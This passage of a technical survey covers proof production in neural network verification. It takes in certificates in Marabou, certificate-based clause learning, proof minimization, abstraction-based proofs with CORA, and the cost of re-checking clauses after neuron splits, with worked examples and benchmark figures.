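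Some bounds follow from a ReLU rather than from a linear equation. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its weighted sum is also at most 5. The verifier stores each such step as a lemma containing the new bound, a certificate for the bound it came from, and the name of the rule used. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

In an appendix, Isac and colleagues explain why a node in the tree can inherit its parent's certificates. Suppose a certificate proves that y is at most the upper bound of x minus the lower bound of z. With x ≤ 4 and z ≥ 1, it proves y ≤ 3. If a later case split lowers the upper bound of x to 2, the same multipliers prove y ≤ 1. Tighter bounds can only strengthen a certificate as long as the equations stay the same, but splitting a merged neuron replaces some of them.

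Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested it on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which 113 were UNSAT. Producing proofs made the verifier 5.7% slower on average, and checking a proof usually took less time than solving the query. Of more than 1.46 million proof-tree leaves, 77 failed the check. The general-purpose solver cvc5 showed that all 77 were UNSAT, in under 20 seconds each. The proofs did not cover preprocessing, and the team had to switch off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds.

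The checker is a program too and may have bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with a checker built in the theorem prover Imandra, including a machine-checked proof of the form of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on.

### Shorter clauses from certificates

A certificate also shows which phases a contradiction depends on. A variable with coefficient 0 plays no part, and every other variable contributes only one of its two bounds. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, an earlier version of the *PICID* paper, use this to build conflict clauses. For each bound in the contradiction, the verifier looks up where the bound came from:

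- if it was part of the query, it adds nothing to the clause;
- if a case split set it, the verifier adds the negation of that phase;
- if a lemma set it, the verifier repeats the procedure on the lemma's certificate.

How the verifier writes the equations affects the length of the clause. In the example above, the contradiction uses s1 = v1, which holds only if the first neuron is active, and s2 ≥ 0, which holds only if the second is. The clause is therefore (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2). Later versions of Marabou use an extra variable a1 = v1 − s1, which is nonnegative in both phases. With the same multipliers, the sum becomes −2x1 + 2x2 − 2a1 − s2, and its largest value is still −2. The contradiction no longer depends on the first neuron's phase, so the clause is ¬r2.

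The experiment that comes closest to measuring the effect of shorter clauses used 2,340 queries about a robot navigation system. Isac and colleagues compared clauses built from certificates with clauses that list the whole trail, and with clauses based on a minimal set of conflicting constraints from the commercial solver Gurobi. On UNSAT queries, verification with each kind of clause was faster than Marabou without clause learning, and certificates gave the largest gain. On SAT queries, certificates made the verifier slightly slower.

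In the later version, PICID solved UNSAT queries on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou did when writing proofs in the same format. For SAT queries, the factor ranged from 0.66 to 2.9. These figures measure the effect of clause learning as a whole, not just that of the shorter clauses.

Checking the proofs also exposed wrong or doubtful answers. On a control systems benchmark, an independent checker rejected PICID's proofs for two UNSAT answers. In another case, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou found the query to be SAT, and gaps in the proof marked the parts of the search that PICID had not properly refuted. A checker could catch an invalid clause after a neuron split in the same way. If a verifier used "w must be active" from the worked example to prune the search on N'', it would have to prove that clause from the equations of N'', but no such proof exists.

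### Tracing lemmas and using up slack

Verifiers store lemmas as they find them, and many turn out to be unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes the unnecessary ones in two steps.

The verifier first traces which lemmas the certificate at a leaf depends on. It marks each lemma whose bound the certificate uses, then does the same for the certificates of the marked lemmas. To avoid cycles, it numbers the lemmas in order of discovery and lets each one depend only on earlier ones. Once the search has finished with a subtree, the verifier can delete the unmarked lemmas there.

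It then looks for lemmas that a contradiction uses but does not need. Suppose the largest value of the left side is −2, which leaves 2 units of slack, and a lemma lowered the upper bound of a variable with coefficient 1 from 1 to 0. Without the lemma, the largest value would be −1, which is still a contradiction, so the verifier can drop the lemma. The procedure drops the lemmas with the smallest effects first and stops when the next one would push the total effect above the slack. As printed, it allows the total effect to equal the slack. At a leaf, this would leave a largest value of 0, which is not a contradiction, so an implementation needs a strict comparison there.

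The table shows averages before and after both steps for three of the six benchmarks.

| | ACAS Xu | Image classifiers | Small networks with max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates per proof | 302,021 → 52,890 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 55,343 → 34,853 |
| Checking time | 66.4 → 7.8 s | 1,633 → 266 s | 2.7 → 1.9 s |
| Verification time | 266 → 295 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s | 60.9 → 59.7 s |

Most of the reduction came from tracing. On ACAS Xu, tracing alone removed 80% of the certificates, and dropping unneeded lemmas raised this to 82.5%. Tracing alone also reduced the number of queries that ran out of memory from 57 of 180 to zero, although 29 timed out, and it raised the number proved UNSAT from 82 to 107.

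### Proving a property through an abstract network

These certificates concern whichever network the verifier searched. If that was an abstract network N', the property of N still needs a proof. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, join two proofs:

- if the query is UNSAT for N', it is UNSAT for N;
- the query is UNSAT for N'.

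Together, these two proofs show that the query is UNSAT for N. They can come from different tools, so any abstraction method works if a checker can confirm that N' over-approximates N. The algorithm runs the usual CEGAR loop with any verifier and produces the two proofs only after an UNSAT answer. It then has to verify N' again with a verifier that records certificates. If either proof fails, it refines N' and continues.

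Rounds that end with a spurious counterexample therefore leave no certificates to reuse. To reuse certificates from those rounds, a verifier would have to record them in every round. This is possible because Marabou builds part of a proof even when a query turns out to be SAT, as Isac and colleagues note in their work on minimization.

Elboher and colleagues work out the over-approximation proof for CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for verification. CORA merges neurons whose values have similar bounds by deleting them and adding an interval to the bias of each neuron they fed. The interval covers everything the deleted neurons could have contributed, so the method needs no inc or dec labels.

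In the paper's example, CORA removes three neurons with bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. Their total contribution lies between −0.55 and −0.45, which a checker can confirm by multiplying the bounds by the weights. It must also confirm that the other weights are unchanged, and it repeats both checks for each merged layer.

Marabou does not accept an interval as a bias, so Elboher and colleagues propose two ways to encode it. One replaces the neuron's equation with two inequalities. The other adds a new input variable p, restricted to the interval, and feeds it directly into the neuron.

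Their example contains a mistake that shows why the encoding needs checking too. They calculate the output range as −0.05 to 0.45, but multiplying an interval by −5 reverses its ends, so the correct range is −0.25 to 0.65. They then use −0.05 and 0.45 as the limits on the bias instead of −0.55 and −0.45. With the three neurons removed, this would make every output at least 0.4 too high. A violation in this example is an output below 0, so the encoded query could be UNSAT even if the original network violates the property. A checker would catch the mistake only if it compared the query given to Marabou with the abstract network.

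Elboher and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress. It contains no implementation or measurements, so their expectation that abstraction will make proofs smaller is untested. They also leave residual reasoning and clause learning to future work.

Refinement in CORA is well suited to reusing certificates, although the paper doesn't discuss this. When the verifier restores the deleted neurons, it can keep the variable p and add an equation that sets p to their actual contribution. As with restoring edges in CNN-Abs, this only adds constraints, so every earlier certificate still works, provided that the interval for p covers the values that the restored neurons can take while earlier layers are still merged.

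The paper gives no proof rule for merging inc and dec neurons, but one would be easy to check. The checker would recompute each maximum, minimum and sum, and confirm the labels. It would also have to confirm that the values arriving at the merged neurons cannot be negative. This check would reject the earlier merge that lowered an output from 9 to 0.

### Re-checking the three clauses after the split

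In the worked example, splitting v replaces the equations of v and w but leaves the output equation, y = 0.1w + t, unchanged. A certificate can therefore use the same final sum on both networks:

0.1w + t − y = 0, with y at least 0.4 for a violation.

The trail refutes a violation if the largest value of the left side is below 0. The table uses bounds computed one neuron at a time.

| Trail | Largest value on N' | Largest value on N'' |
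|---|---|---|
| z inactive | 0.25 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.15 | 0.15 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.25 |
| w inactive | 0 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| v inactive (v1 and v2 on N'') | 0 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| z and w inactive | 0 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |

The proof that z must be active still works, with new bounds. On N', if z is inactive, v is at most 1.5 and w is at most 2.5. On N'', v1 and v2 are each at most 1, so w is at most 1.5 and y is at most 0.15. The old lemma about v no longer applies, but the verifier only needs some upper bound on w below 4.

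Dropping unneeded lemmas makes this proof even easier to reuse. At the root of the search on N', w is at most 3.5. With this bound the sum is at most 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05, so the tighter bound of 2.5 was unnecessary. The bound of 3.5 also holds on N'' without being recomputed, because w is an inc neuron and its value cannot rise when the verifier undoes the merge. The same applies to upper bounds on other later inc neurons and lower bounds on later dec neurons. However, a proof with fewer lemmas has less slack, which makes it more sensitive to other changes.

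The proof that w must be active breaks at the equation for v. Write s_z and s_w for the weighted sums of z and w, and a for v minus its own weighted sum, which is never negative. On N', adding multiples of the equations gives

s_z = 0.5·s_w − a − 1.25.

If w is inactive, s_w is at most 0, so s_z is at most −1.25 and z is inactive too. The inputs x1 and x2 have cancelled out. If we divide v's multiplier equally between v1 and v2, they no longer cancel, and the result on N'' is

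s_z = 0.5·s_w + 1.5(x1 + x2) − 0.5(a1 + a2) − 1.25,

where a1 and a2 are the corresponding differences for v1 and v2. This only shows that s_z is at most 1.75, which is worse than the limit of 0.5 that follows from the box. No other choice of multipliers can refute the branch, because it contains the real violation (1, 1). The proof that v must be active fails for the same reason.

The last row of the table is the clause (rz ∨ rw), which the guards reject although it is valid on N''. Its certificate uses only w = 0, t = 0 and the output equation. These all still hold, so the clause can be kept after re-checking.

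### What re-checking costs

To check a guard condition, the verifier only has to look at each literal in the clause and its neuron's label. To re-check a certificate, it has to combine equations, compute bounds for the new network, and re-check every lemma the certificate uses. It also has to store all of these.

The proof minimization results give a rough idea of how long checking takes. On ACAS Xu, the reduced proofs had 52,890 certificates on average and took 7.8 seconds to check, or about 0.15 milliseconds per certificate. This was about 3% of the verification time. For the image classifiers, checking took about 17% of the verification time after minimization and longer than verification before it. These ratios are approximate because the verification times include SAT queries and the checking times don't. They also come from checks on an unchanged network, where the verifier doesn't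 have to compute new bounds or find new multipliers.

It therefore makes sense to apply the guards first and re-check only the clauses they reject. If a certificate fails, the clause may still be valid, and the verifier can solve a linear program to look for new multipliers. If none exist, it has to search the branch or drop the clause. This extra work is worthwhile only if the clause prunes enough of the later search.

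None of these papers re-checks certificates after a neuron split. DeepInc is the closest existing tool. Its success rate is high after small weight changes, but this may not hold after a split, which can change a few weights by much more.
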